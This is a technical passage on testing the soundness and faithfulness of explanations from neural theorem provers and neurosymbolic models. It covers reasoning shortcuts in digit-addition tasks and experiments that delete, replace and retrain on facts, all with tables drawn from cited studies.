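No one seems to have published a proof that the rules decoded from an NTP are sound or complete for it, or that they can't be. Tena Cucala and colleagues list NTPs among the systems that provide no way to extract rules, although Rocktäschel and Riedel print decoded rules. Still, some answers follow directly from how an NTP computes its scores.

The counting problem does not arise in an NTP, because it takes the maximum score over its proofs. If Alice meets ten flu patients, her score is no higher than if she had met only the one who provides the best proof.

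Soundness is also easy to guarantee if the NTP searches all its proofs and allows only one rule in each. Suppose the NTP predicts every fact that scores above $\beta$, and a program prints only the decoded rules with confidence above $\beta$. When the facts satisfy a printed rule's conditions exactly, the corresponding proof's score equals the rule's confidence. That score is above $\beta$, so the model predicts the rule's conclusion. Restricting the printed rules in this way corresponds to the condition $\gamma\ge\beta$ for DRUM.

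Soft matches make the extracted rules incomplete. In the earlier grandparent example, a learned vector had a similarity of 0.80 to fatherOf and 0.78 to motherOf. With a threshold of 0.75, the model predicts that Mona is Bart's grandparent, but the printed rule doesn't derive this because it covers only fathers. Printing a rule for every predicate above the threshold, instead of only the nearest one, would allow the rules to derive this prediction.

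Constants need the same treatment. One could list all the pairs of constants whose similarity exceeds the threshold as facts of the form near(BART, LISA), including each constant paired with itself, and insert them wherever the NTP compares two constants:

```
grandpaOf(X, Y) :- near(X, X1), fatherOf(X1, Z),
                   near(Z, Z1), parentOf(Z1, Y1), near(Y1, Y)
```

An ordinary logic program would predict exactly what the NTP does if it had such rules for every combination of predicates above the threshold, and similar rules for direct matches. Logicians have studied translations of this kind for other systems. *Similarity-based Reasoning in Qualified Logic Programming* (2010) discusses two translations that turn a program with similarities into a classical one for a fixed degree of similarity.

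A soft match has an exact symbolic counterpart only at a fixed threshold and for names that already have trained embeddings. Explaining a ranking would require a different program for each threshold. A person added to the knowledge base after training has no trained embedding, so their similarity to other people can't be measured. Sadeghian and colleagues consider NTPs not fully interpretable because they need embeddings to make predictions, whereas DRUM needs only its rules. The translation would also be very large. If five predicates match in each of a rule's three positions, one learned rule becomes 125, and the 40,943 constants of WN18 form 838 million pairs to check.

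Pruning can make an exact translation into rules impossible, because adding a fact can remove a prediction of a pruned NTP but never a conclusion of ordinary rules. In the earlier example, one more fact about Abe lowered the score of grandfatherOf(ABE, BART) from 0.90 to 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, no Datalog rule set can match both answers. Graph neural networks, which are also used to complete knowledge bases, can have a more severe form of this problem because their negative weights allow additional facts to cancel a prediction. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) reports that networks trained without restrictions had no sound Datalog rules.

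Anyone with a trained NTP can measure how incomplete its printed rules are by collecting the facts the model predicts, strictly applying the decoded rules above a chosen threshold, and counting how many of the predictions those rules derive. Cornelio and Thost also applied an NTP's decoded rules strictly, but they compared the results with the true rules behind the data, not with the model's own predictions. If the rules derive as small a share of the predictions as DRUM's do, they are a poor guide to the model, and a reader has to examine the proofs of individual answers.

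## Checking whether the symbols mean what their names say

Reading a proof premise by premise only works if each premise means what its words suggest. This is a minor worry with a hand-made knowledge base, because the person who entered fatherOf(ABE, HOMER) knew what it meant. It is more serious when a learned component turns text or images into premises, because a proof can then be valid and describe the computation correctly while its premises are false or worded more precisely than anything the model computed.

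### Sentences as premises

Minervini and colleagues let the Greedy NTP use sentences as facts. They replaced some of the facts in Countries with sentences such as "UK is neighbouring with IRELAND". The two names become constants, and the rest of the sentence becomes a predicate, with the markers [arg1] and [arg2] in place of the names. This is one of the rules the model learned:

```
locatedIn(X, Y) :- "X is a neighboring state to Z"(X, Z),
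                   "Z is located in Y"(Z, Y)
```

A proof that uses this rule looks as if the model had read two sentences. In fact, it used one vector for each, the average of the learned vectors $V_w$ of the words and markers in the pattern $t$:

$$\text{encode}(t)=\frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{w\in t}V_w$$

For "[arg1] is located in [arg2]", this is

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\bigl(V_{\text{[arg1]}}+V_{\text{is}}+V_{\text{located}}+V_{\text{in}}+V_{\text{[arg2]}}\bigr)$$

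Swapping the two markers only reorders the sum, so "[arg2] is located in [arg1]" gets the same vector as "[arg1] is located in [arg2]", and the two patterns match with a similarity of 1.

Suppose a program lists the constants of each sentence alphabetically. It stores "FRANCE is located in EUROPE" as "[arg2] is located in [arg1]"(EUROPE, FRANCE), and the false sentence "EUROPE is located in FRANCE" as "[arg1] is located in [arg2]"(EUROPE, FRANCE). The model treats these as the same fact. The direction is preserved only if the program always lists the constants in the order they appear in the sentence.

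In the sentence patterns that Minervini and colleagues list, the first constant comes first. But another of their printed rules, neighborOf(X, Y) :- "Y is a neighboring state to X"(X, Y), puts the second one first. The wording "X is a neighboring state to Y" would fit the vector equally well. Swapping the two makes no difference here because bordering is mutual, but in a rule about location it would reverse the meaning.

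Small words like "not" also have little effect on the average. Adding "not" to a five-token pattern moves the average by a sixth of the distance between "not" and the old average. If that distance is 1, the original NTP's formula gives the pattern and its negation a similarity of 0.85. Training could push "not" much further away, but only if the training sentences included cases where the negation mattered.

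Averaging gives "is situated in" and "is located in" similar vectors from the start, because the phrases share most of their words. The model ranked answers consistently better with the averages than when it treated each sentence as an unrelated predicate. Minervini and colleagues deliberately chose the simplest encoder to see whether even that would help, and other encoders could replace it. A reader can test what a printed sentence contributed by scrambling its words and running the query again, but with this encoder the score will never change, because averaging ignores word order.

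### Right answers from swapped digits

DeepProbLog connects ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language that DeepSoftLog also builds on, to neural networks that process images or text. The networks assign a probability to each possible interpretation of an input, and the logic program derives the answer from these interpretations. Training usually needs labels only for the final answer, not for the steps in between. *DPNL* describes this as a key advantage of such systems.

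A standard test is adding handwritten digits, as in the DeepProofLog experiment. For two single digits, the program needs only one rule, in which A and B are images and the network supplies the `digit` facts:

```
sum(A, B, S) :- digit(A, X), digit(B, Y), S is X + Y
```

Suppose every training example consists of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, labelled with their sum, 1. Let $a$ be the probability that the network reads a handwritten 0 as 0, and $b$ the probability that it reads a handwritten 1 as 1. If it considers only these two digits, the probability of the right sum is

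$$P(S=1)=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

This equals 1 when $a=b=1$ and also when $a=b=0$, where the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Both networks have a training loss of zero, so we can't tell them apart by adding more examples of the same kind. The starting point determines which one training produces, because increasing $a$ improves the score if $b$ is above 0.5 and worsens it if $b$ is below 0.5.

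Given a picture of a 0 and a picture of a 1, the swapped network produces this proof:

```
digit(IMAGE1, 1)          (the image shows a 0)
digit(IMAGE2, 0)          (the image shows a 1)
1 + 0 = 1
sum(IMAGE1, IMAGE2, 1)
```

Both premises are false, even though the conclusion is true, the rule is correct and the inference is valid. The proof also describes exactly what the program did.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as an unintended reading of the inputs that fits the training answers as well as any other. Its main example is a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. The car's network can mistake pedestrians for red lights without causing a wrong decision. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will be that the light was red. The mistake becomes dangerous if an ambulance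 reuses the network with an extra rule allowing it to cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance will then drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for explanations. An explanation from such a system is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't explain how the network produced its symbols.

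### When shortcuts arise

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting shortcuts. Let $\alpha$ be a relabelling, which replaces the true symbols $g$ of an input with the ones the network reads, and let $\beta(g)$ be the answer that the rules give for $g$. The number of relabellings that fit the training data is

$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\bigr]$$

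One of these is the correct reading, and the others are shortcuts. With only the digits 0 and 1, there are four relabellings to consider:

| 0 and 1 read as | Sum for a 0 and a 1 | Sum for two 0s | Sum for two 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The training data contain only the first kind of pair, so the first two rows both fit the data. Adding a single pair of 0s labelled 0 would rule out every reading except the correct one.

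More varied data don't always help, because under the rules two readings of the symbols may give the same answer on every input. If the program computes whether the two digits differ, instead of their sum, the swapped network is right about every possible pair. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules. It also shows that checking for swaps isn't enough, since a longer cycle of symbols can give correct answers even when every swap causes errors. For example, suppose a network learns rock, paper, scissors from pictures of two hands and the name of the winner. If it swaps only rock and paper, it will get some games wrong. But it can read rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, and still name every winner correctly.

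The network's design also determines which relabellings it can learn. A network that sees both images at once doesn't have to read either digit. It could label every pair that sums to 10 as an 8 and a 2, as *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out. Marconato and colleagues trained such networks on all the possible pairs of digits and kept 30 DeepProbLog models that fitted the sums almost perfectly. Of these, 96.7% had learned a shortcut. When they made the network read each digit separately, none of the models learned one.

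The last factor is the training objective. If it rewards only correct answers, it does not favor the intended reading over a shortcut that also produces them.

### Finding a shortcut

Accuracy on test data that resembles the training data can't reveal a shortcut, since a shortcut gives the right answers there. The most direct check is to label the intermediate symbols for some inputs and compare the labels with the network's readings. Marconato and colleagues did this for two tasks. In one, DeepProbLog learned to add digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. In the other, it learned to choose driving actions from real street scenes described by 21 concepts. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

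| Task | Final answers | Intermediate symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Driving | 71.4 | 39.4 |

In the first task, the network classified almost no digits correctly, even though it processed each image separately and scored well on the sums.

Another check is to test the network on combinations missing from the training data. Given two 0s, the swapped network wrongly answers 2. This check needs labels only for the final answers, but it can't expose a symmetry that holds for every input, as when the task is to tell whether two digits differ.

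One can also train several networks from different starting points and compare their readings. If two of them give the right answers but read the same image differently, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the readings are correct, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called bears that uses disagreement to warn users. It trains a group of typically five to ten networks and encourages them to find different readings. The average of their predictions is then uncertain about pedestrians and red lights, which the rules allow the networks to confuse, but confident about green lights.

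The overview also warns about concept collapse, a measure that detects when a network merges different symbols into one. A network that swaps 0 and 1 keeps them apart, so it scores perfectly on this measure.

Some checks are possible before training. A program called countrss uses a task's rules and the combinations in its data to estimate how many shortcuts the task allows. Another procedure tests whether the rules allow only the intended reading of the symbols.

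### Reducing shortcuts

The obvious remedy is to add examples that rule out the wrong readings. Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested this in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, using the digits 0 to 4. They first gave the systems only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two determine how to read 0 and 1, but the others allow three readings of 2, 3 and 4. One of the wrong ones reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, which still gives 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. They then added more sums. Their own system encodes the rules as matrices and ties each entry to one statement about the images. NeurASP is an older system that combines a network with a logic solver. The table gives the percentage of digits read correctly.

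| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takemura and Inoue's | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

About 41% of the test images show a 0 or a 1. A network that reads these two digits correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly, as both shortcuts do, therefore scores 41.1%. With 0 + 2 = 2 added, only the correct reading fits all the sums. Takemura and Inoue's system still misread almost a third of the digits after this addition, so the remaining errors occur because training hadn't found the correct reading, not because the rules were ambiguous.

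Shortcuts alone can't explain DeepProbLog's 0.2% either. Any reading that fits the four sums gets 0 and 1 right and so scores at least 41%. DeepProbLog must have failed to fit the sums in this experiment, so the comparison is weak evidence that its kind of reasoning is more prone to shortcuts.

In a second experiment, the systems received no labelled 6s, only the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s, by never classifying a turned image as a 9. DeepProbLog classified 93.7% of the turned 6s as something other than 9 and recognised none of the upright ones. Takemura and Inoue's system recognised 92.3% of the upright 6s. The researchers credit the direct link between statements and matrix entries, but acknowledge that it can't be the whole explanation, because NeurASP has such a link and recognised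 no 6s, while DeepStochLog lacks it and recognised 97.7%.

Labelling some of the intermediate symbols also helps, though sometimes only when combined with other measures. In the task with 16 pairs of digits, Marconato and colleagues tried labels for some digits, an *entropy* term that rewards the network for using all the digits about equally often, and a *reconstruction* term that requires it to redraw the image from the digits it predicted.

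| Added to DeepProbLog | Sums | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Some digit labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy and some digit labels | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 |

Using the entropy term alone gave the highest score for sums in the table, but the model read almost no digits correctly, so anyone choosing a model by its final answers would have chosen this one. In the driving task, adding concept labels raised the score for the intermediate symbols from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the score for the actions from 71.4 to 68.2.

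Another approach is to train the network on two tasks that need the same symbols. On a dataset with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's score for reading the digits was 0.0 after training on sums and 37.6 after training on products, but 99.8 after training on both. The second task has to break the symmetry the first leaves. Exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, so the overview is mistaken in giving the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2 as a case where the two tasks together permit only the correct reading. Also asking which digit is larger would rule out the exchange.

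If a network has only swapped its symbols, a person can swap the names back after training. This works for the network that swaps 0 and 1, but not for the one that maps both 2 and 4 to 3, because renaming can't separate two digits that the network has merged.

### What explicit premises make possible

Someone who looks at the swapped network's proof next to the two images can see at once that both premises are wrong, without knowing anything about the network or the training data. A purely neural model that goes straight from the images to the sum would give the same correct answer but no premises to check. Marra and colleagues (2026) add that a user can correct a wrong symbol, see how the answer changes, and use the correction to train the network further.

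Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, measured how much such checks help when a language model writes the premises. In one of their experiments, the model turns a contract into facts, and a conventional solver derives the answer. Their system answers only if two separate attempts give the same result. With DeepSeek, checking the facts behind each answer against the contract removed a quarter of the wrong answers that had met this agreement requirement, but the system also answered fewer questions.

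A language model also does this checking, but Li and colleagues warn that it can share the bias of the model that wrote the facts. A person doesn't have that problem, but can check a premise only if its source is available. A printed proof should therefore include the source image or sentence next to each premise that a network supplied.

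## Testing an explanation by removing or changing facts

Comparing a premise with its source shows whether the premise is true. To find out whether the answer depends on that premise, someone has to change the knowledge base and run the model again.

### Four tests

1. Delete the facts that the proof cites, first one at a time and then together, and rerun the query.
2. Put them back, delete all the other facts, and rerun it.
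3. Replace a cited fact with an irrelevant one and rerun it.
4. Retrain the model from several new random starts and compare the proofs it gives for the query.

The first three tests leave the rules and embeddings as they are.

| Test | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a cited fact | The score collapses | The fact is necessary, because every good proof uses it |
| Delete a cited fact | The score drops slightly | Another proof does nearly as well without the fact |
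| Keep only the cited facts | The score stays the same | The cited facts are sufficient |
| Replace a cited fact | The score stays the same | The score doesn't depend on what the fact states |
| Retrain | Most runs give the same proof | The proof is stable |
| Retrain | The proofs differ | The random start helped to determine the proof, though each proof may be faithful to its own model |

In the running example, the winning proof of grandpaOf(ABE, BART) applies R1 to F1 (Abe is Homer's father) and F2 (Homer is Bart's parent). It doesn't use F3 (Abe is Lisa's grandfather).

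| Change | Score | Best proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | R1, with F1 and F2 |
| Delete F2 | 0.85 | F3 directly |
| Delete F1 and F2 | 0.85 | F3 directly |
| Delete F2 and F3 | 0.20 | Two proofs tied |
| Keep only F1 and F2 | 0.90 | R1, with F1 and F2 |
| Replace F2 with employedIn(MOE, SPRINGFIELD) | 0.85 | F3 directly |

The proof through R1 produced the 0.90 score, but its facts were not necessary for the answer. Without them, the model still answers yes with high confidence, using a proof that goes through Lisa.

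### Why a small drop doesn't refute a proof

If an NTP searches all its proofs, its score after a deletion is the score of the best proof that uses none of the deleted facts. Deleting a fact used in the winning proof therefore lowers the score by that proof's lead over the best remaining one. The size of the drop depends on how well the best remaining proof scores, but the winning proof set the original score whether the drop is 0.05 or 0.70.

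The Greedy NTP's two printed proofs that Congo is part of Africa use different facts and score 0.995 and 0.787. Deleting has_part(AFRICA, CONGO) would leave the second proof intact, so the score should stay at 0.787 or higher, even though the model used that fact.

Deleting the *other* facts is a better way to catch a wrong explanation. In a full search, removing a fact that the winning proof doesn't use can't change the score. If the score falls, the printed proof isn't the one that produced it. The second test makes all these deletions at once, so a correctly extracted proof always passes. For an NTP, this mainly checks the extraction code. (In a pruned search, deleting a fact can even raise the score, as removing the fact about Herb did in the earlier example.)

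Overturning the answer requires breaking every good proof. With a threshold of 0.5, the smallest sets of facts whose removal does this are F1 with F3 and F2 with F3. Both sets include F3, which does not appear in the printed proof, and neither set forms a sensible argument. The facts whose removal overturns an answer may therefore differ from the facts in its proof.

Replacing a fact with an irrelevant one has the same effect on a full search as deleting it. Replacing it with one that is nearly right is more informative. Suppose we delete F3 and change F2 to parentOf(HOMER, LISA). R1 now has to match LISA with BART, and the query scores 0.85, compared with 0.20 if F2 is missing. So the model would accept Abe as Bart's grandpa from facts that don't include Bart.

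### What deletion leaves in place

Deleting F2 after training doesn't remove its influence on the embeddings. F2 is the only fact about Bart, and proving F3 from it in training moved the embeddings of LISA and BART closer together. The 0.85 that remains without F2 depends on that similarity.

A model trained without F2 would never match LISA with BART while proving a known fact. If training still included BART as a constant, it could generate the corrupted statement grandfatherOf(ABE, BART), whose best proof would match BART with LISA through F3. Since the target score for a corrupted statement is 0, training would push their embeddings apart. The alternative proof would then probably score much lower, so F2 mattered more to the answer than the first test suggests.

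Deleting a fact tests whether the trained model needs it to give an answer, while retraining after the deletion tests whether the model would have learned to give that answer without it. Retraining also changes the random initialization, so the comparison should include some models retrained on the complete knowledge base.

### Removing facts and retraining

Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tested Kelpie, their method for explaining link predictors that don't produce proofs. Kelpie looks for the smallest set of training facts whose removal would change the model's top answer. For each model and dataset, the researchers took 100 correct predictions, removed the facts Kelpie had chosen, retrained the model and counted how many answers were no longer ranked first. The table gives the results for ComplEx. CRIAGE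 is an older method that picks one fact by an approximate calculation.

| Dataset | Kelpie, one fact | Kelpie, several facts allowed | CRIAGE, one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 58% | 85% | 3% |
| FB15k-237 | 44% | 59% | 9% |
| WN18 | 68% | 91% | 5% |
| WN18RR | 70% | 98% | 18% |
| YAGO3-10 | 87% | 96% | 5% |

The CRIAGE column works as a control. Removing CRIAGE's facts and retraining changed few answers, so retraining alone can't explain the losses in the other columns.

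Removing several facts was more effective than removing one because more than one fact often supported a prediction. For the prediction that Penarth is in Wales, two older methods selected the fact that Penarth is in South Wales. Removing that fact and retraining the model did not change the prediction, because the knowledge base also places Penarth in Glamorgan and the Vale of Glamorgan. The prediction changed only when all three facts were removed. *eXpath* (2024) also reports that removing a single fact often fails to change a prediction in dense datasets such as FB15k and FB15k-237.

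Kelpie's explanations are not proofs, however. To explain who Abe is grandpa of, Kelpie would consider only the facts that mention Abe, F1 and F3. Deleting both lowers the score in the running example to 0.20, but the explanation could never include F2, the step from Homer to Bart.

The results also depend on the set-up. In *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 50 top-ranked predictions, again with ComplEx and FB15k-237. After they removed Kelpie's facts and retrained, 72% of the predictions still ranked first, compared with 41% in the original experiment. When each explanation was limited to one fact, 78% still ranked first. Kelpie's longer explanations changed more predictions, but they averaged 3.92 facts, so they aren't clearly better. Lonardi and colleagues argue that researchers should always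 report an explanation's length together with its effect.

Sufficiency is harder to test by retraining because, as Lonardi and colleagues point out, a model trained on only two or three facts would hardly learn meaningful embeddings. Rossi and colleagues instead added the chosen facts to other entities and checked whether the model then made the same prediction for them. Kelpie explained the prediction that the actor Utpal Dutt is Indian by the facts that he lived in Kolkata, was a Hindu, and was of Indian and Bengali ethnicity. If these facts are sufficient, adding them to a random person should make the model predict that the person is Indian. With ComplEx, such transfers succeeded 94.5% of the time on FB15k but only 37.7% on FB15k-237.

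This test doesn't suit explanations with several steps. Lonardi and colleagues give the example of a path from Paris to Île-de-France to France to Europe. The whole path explains why Paris is in Europe, but the transfer method can return only the first step, because the other steps don't mention Paris.

### Keeping only the cited facts

Testing a model on only the cited facts is practical without retraining if the model can answer from whatever facts it receives. Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025) did this in *RAW-Explainer* with NBFNet, a graph neural network that learns to search for paths. Their explainer selects a small, mostly connected set of facts for each query, and NBFNet must answer from those facts alone. As a baseline, they selected facts by a random walk from the query's entity, without using the model. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the true answer.

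| Facts kept | WN18RR, explainer | WN18RR, random walk | FB15k-237, explainer | FB15k-237, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.455 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.499 | 0.462 | 0.234 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.299 | 0.180 |

NBFNet with all its facts scored 0.551 on WN18RR and 0.422 on FB15k-237, measured on a separate set of validation queries. So keeping 25 facts preserved most of its performance on WN18RR but little on the denser FB15k-237.

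The random walk did nearly as well as the explainer on WN18RR, and it did better there when Kubo and colleagues kept 25 facts for a different network, RED-GNN (0.391 against 0.339). A set of facts can therefore be sufficient simply because it covers the right neighbourhood. The main test also gives higher scores to explanations that lead to the *true* answer, even where the model had given a wrong one, so it doesn't strictly measure faithfulness.

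Kubo and colleagues trained NBFNet on NELL-995 and then removed a random 10% of the facts. Its score fell from 0.462 to 0.130, while the score of a version trained with some facts missing fell only from 0.472 to 0.455. The first network evidently performs poorly on an incomplete knowledge base, whichever facts are missing. A large drop after deleting the cited facts could have the same cause, so the test needs a comparison with random deletions of the same size. An NTP with a full search doesn't have this problem at query time, because facts outside the best proof don't affect its score.

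### Replacing facts with nonsense

Deleting facts can also make a model appear to rely on their content when it doesn't. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested models that use a knowledge base as a supplement and whose explanations are the parts of it that received the most weight. They trained each model normally, froze it and then corrupted the entire knowledge base. MHGRN answers multiple-choice science questions with the help of common-sense facts, and RippleNet recommends music. MHGRN is scored by accuracy and RippleNet by ROC-AUC, both out of 100.

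| Knowledge base | MHGRN, OpenBookQA | RippleNet, Last.FM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0 | 56.2 |
| Every predicate replaced with an implausible one | 67.6 | 56.2 |
| All but ten facts deleted | 67.6 | 46.0 |
| Baseline model without a knowledge base | 62.0 | 50.8 |

Deleting RippleNet's facts made it perform worse than a model that never had any, so it depended on them. But it performed just as well when the facts were nonsense as when they were true. It apparently used which items were connected but not how they were connected, which a deletion test alone would not have shown.

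MHGRN scored 66.4 even when Raman and colleagues replaced everything it had computed from the knowledge base with zeros, so most of its advantage over the baseline must have come from something other than the facts it was given at test time. On another set of questions, CommonsenseQA, the same replacement of predicates did remove the benefit, lowering accuracy from 57.2 to 52.2, slightly below the baseline's 53.4.

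An NTP is less prone to this failure because every proof compares predicates. If F3 is removed and F2 has an unrelated predicate, the score of the grandpa query falls to 0.20. The test would be more informative for DeepProofLog, which starts from the scores of the link predictor RotatE. If scrambling the facts barely changed DeepProofLog's rankings, the proofs would have contributed little to them.

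### Asking people about paths

In other tests, people judge whether a path is a good reason for the answer. Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, built a benchmark for this from Wikidata. They collected about 16 million paths of up to three steps, each connecting the two entities of a test fact. Since there were too many to judge, they grouped the paths by rule and had annotators rate 102,694 examples as reasonable (1), partly reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0).

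One rule infers a musician's instrument from what people in their occupation use. For example, Sheryl Crow is a guitarist and guitarists use guitars, so the rule infers that she plays the guitar. Annotators rated examples of this rule highly. Another rule infers that a film's cast includes the producer's spouse. Annotators rated it 0, but it led to a correct answer for *Victor/Victoria*, whose producer, Blake Edwards, was married to its star, Julie Andrews.

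Lv and colleagues then tested nine systems, some in several versions. A system's overall score is the share of test facts for which it finds a path, multiplied by the average rating of those paths.

| System | Facts with a path | Average rating | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-LP | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| AnyBURL, a conventional rule miner | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| MINERVA, a learned path search | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
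| RuleGuider, a path search guided by AnyBURL's rules | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| Best available path for each fact | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

Neural-LP had by far the best-rated paths, but it produced paths for only a tenth of the facts because it used only its high-confidence rules as explanations. The last row shows that the data is part of the problem. Some facts, such as how a person died, seldom have a reasonable path, so a system that must always show a path will often show a bad one.

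These ratings measure plausibility, so a badly rated path may still be faithful.

Other studies also suggest that a path's influence on a model is separate from its value to a person. In *SalKG*, a 2021 paper on learning from explanations, ten annotators rated the paths with the highest, median and lowest measured influence on a model's answer. They found all three kinds about equally useful, with the median ones slightly ahead. The survey in *KGExplainer* (2024) also measured plausibility, by asking people to choose the best explanation of why a model had predicted a link. They chose the paper's own method over Kelpie, DRUM and PaGE-Link (another path-based method) in 65 of 78 answers.

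### Do people make better decisions with paths?

In a pilot study reported in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, twelve experts (five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists) judged 16 predictions by TxGNN, a graph neural network that suggests new uses for existing drugs. With path explanations, their accuracy rose by 46% and their confidence by 49%, and they took longer to decide.

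This is encouraging, but the evidence for better accuracy is weak (p = 0.044). Because 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 75%, so explanations could have raised accuracy just by making people more trusting. A stronger test would separately report how often people accepted the wrong predictions, and would include convincing paths that the model hadn't used.

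GRainsaCK (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) is software that tests explanations on a language model instead of a human user. The language model guesses the link predictor's answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. This is much cheaper than a user study, but it favors proof paths because they usually contain the answer. Given has_part(AFRICA, CONGO) and a question about Congo, a language model could guess "Africa" just by copying the other name in the fact.

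### Applying the tests to NTPs

None of the studies above tested an NTP. Lv and colleagues cite the NTP and the Conditional Theorem Prover, but Neural-LP was the only differentiable rule learner they ran. De Jong and Sha's repeated training with planted rules comes closest to the fourth test. Their NTP recovered even the simplest kind of rule in only about half of its runs, which suggests that its proofs would often change between runs too. Confirming this would require retraining on the same data and comparing the proofs of the same queries.

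GRainsaCK supports FTREE, a dataset that would suit such an experiment. It contains artificial family trees generated with handwritten rules and records which facts led to each conclusion. A researcher could check whether an NTP's proof cites those facts, then delete or replace the facts it cites. If the NTP reached the right answer from other facts, deleting them would show whether it had also learned the intended proof.
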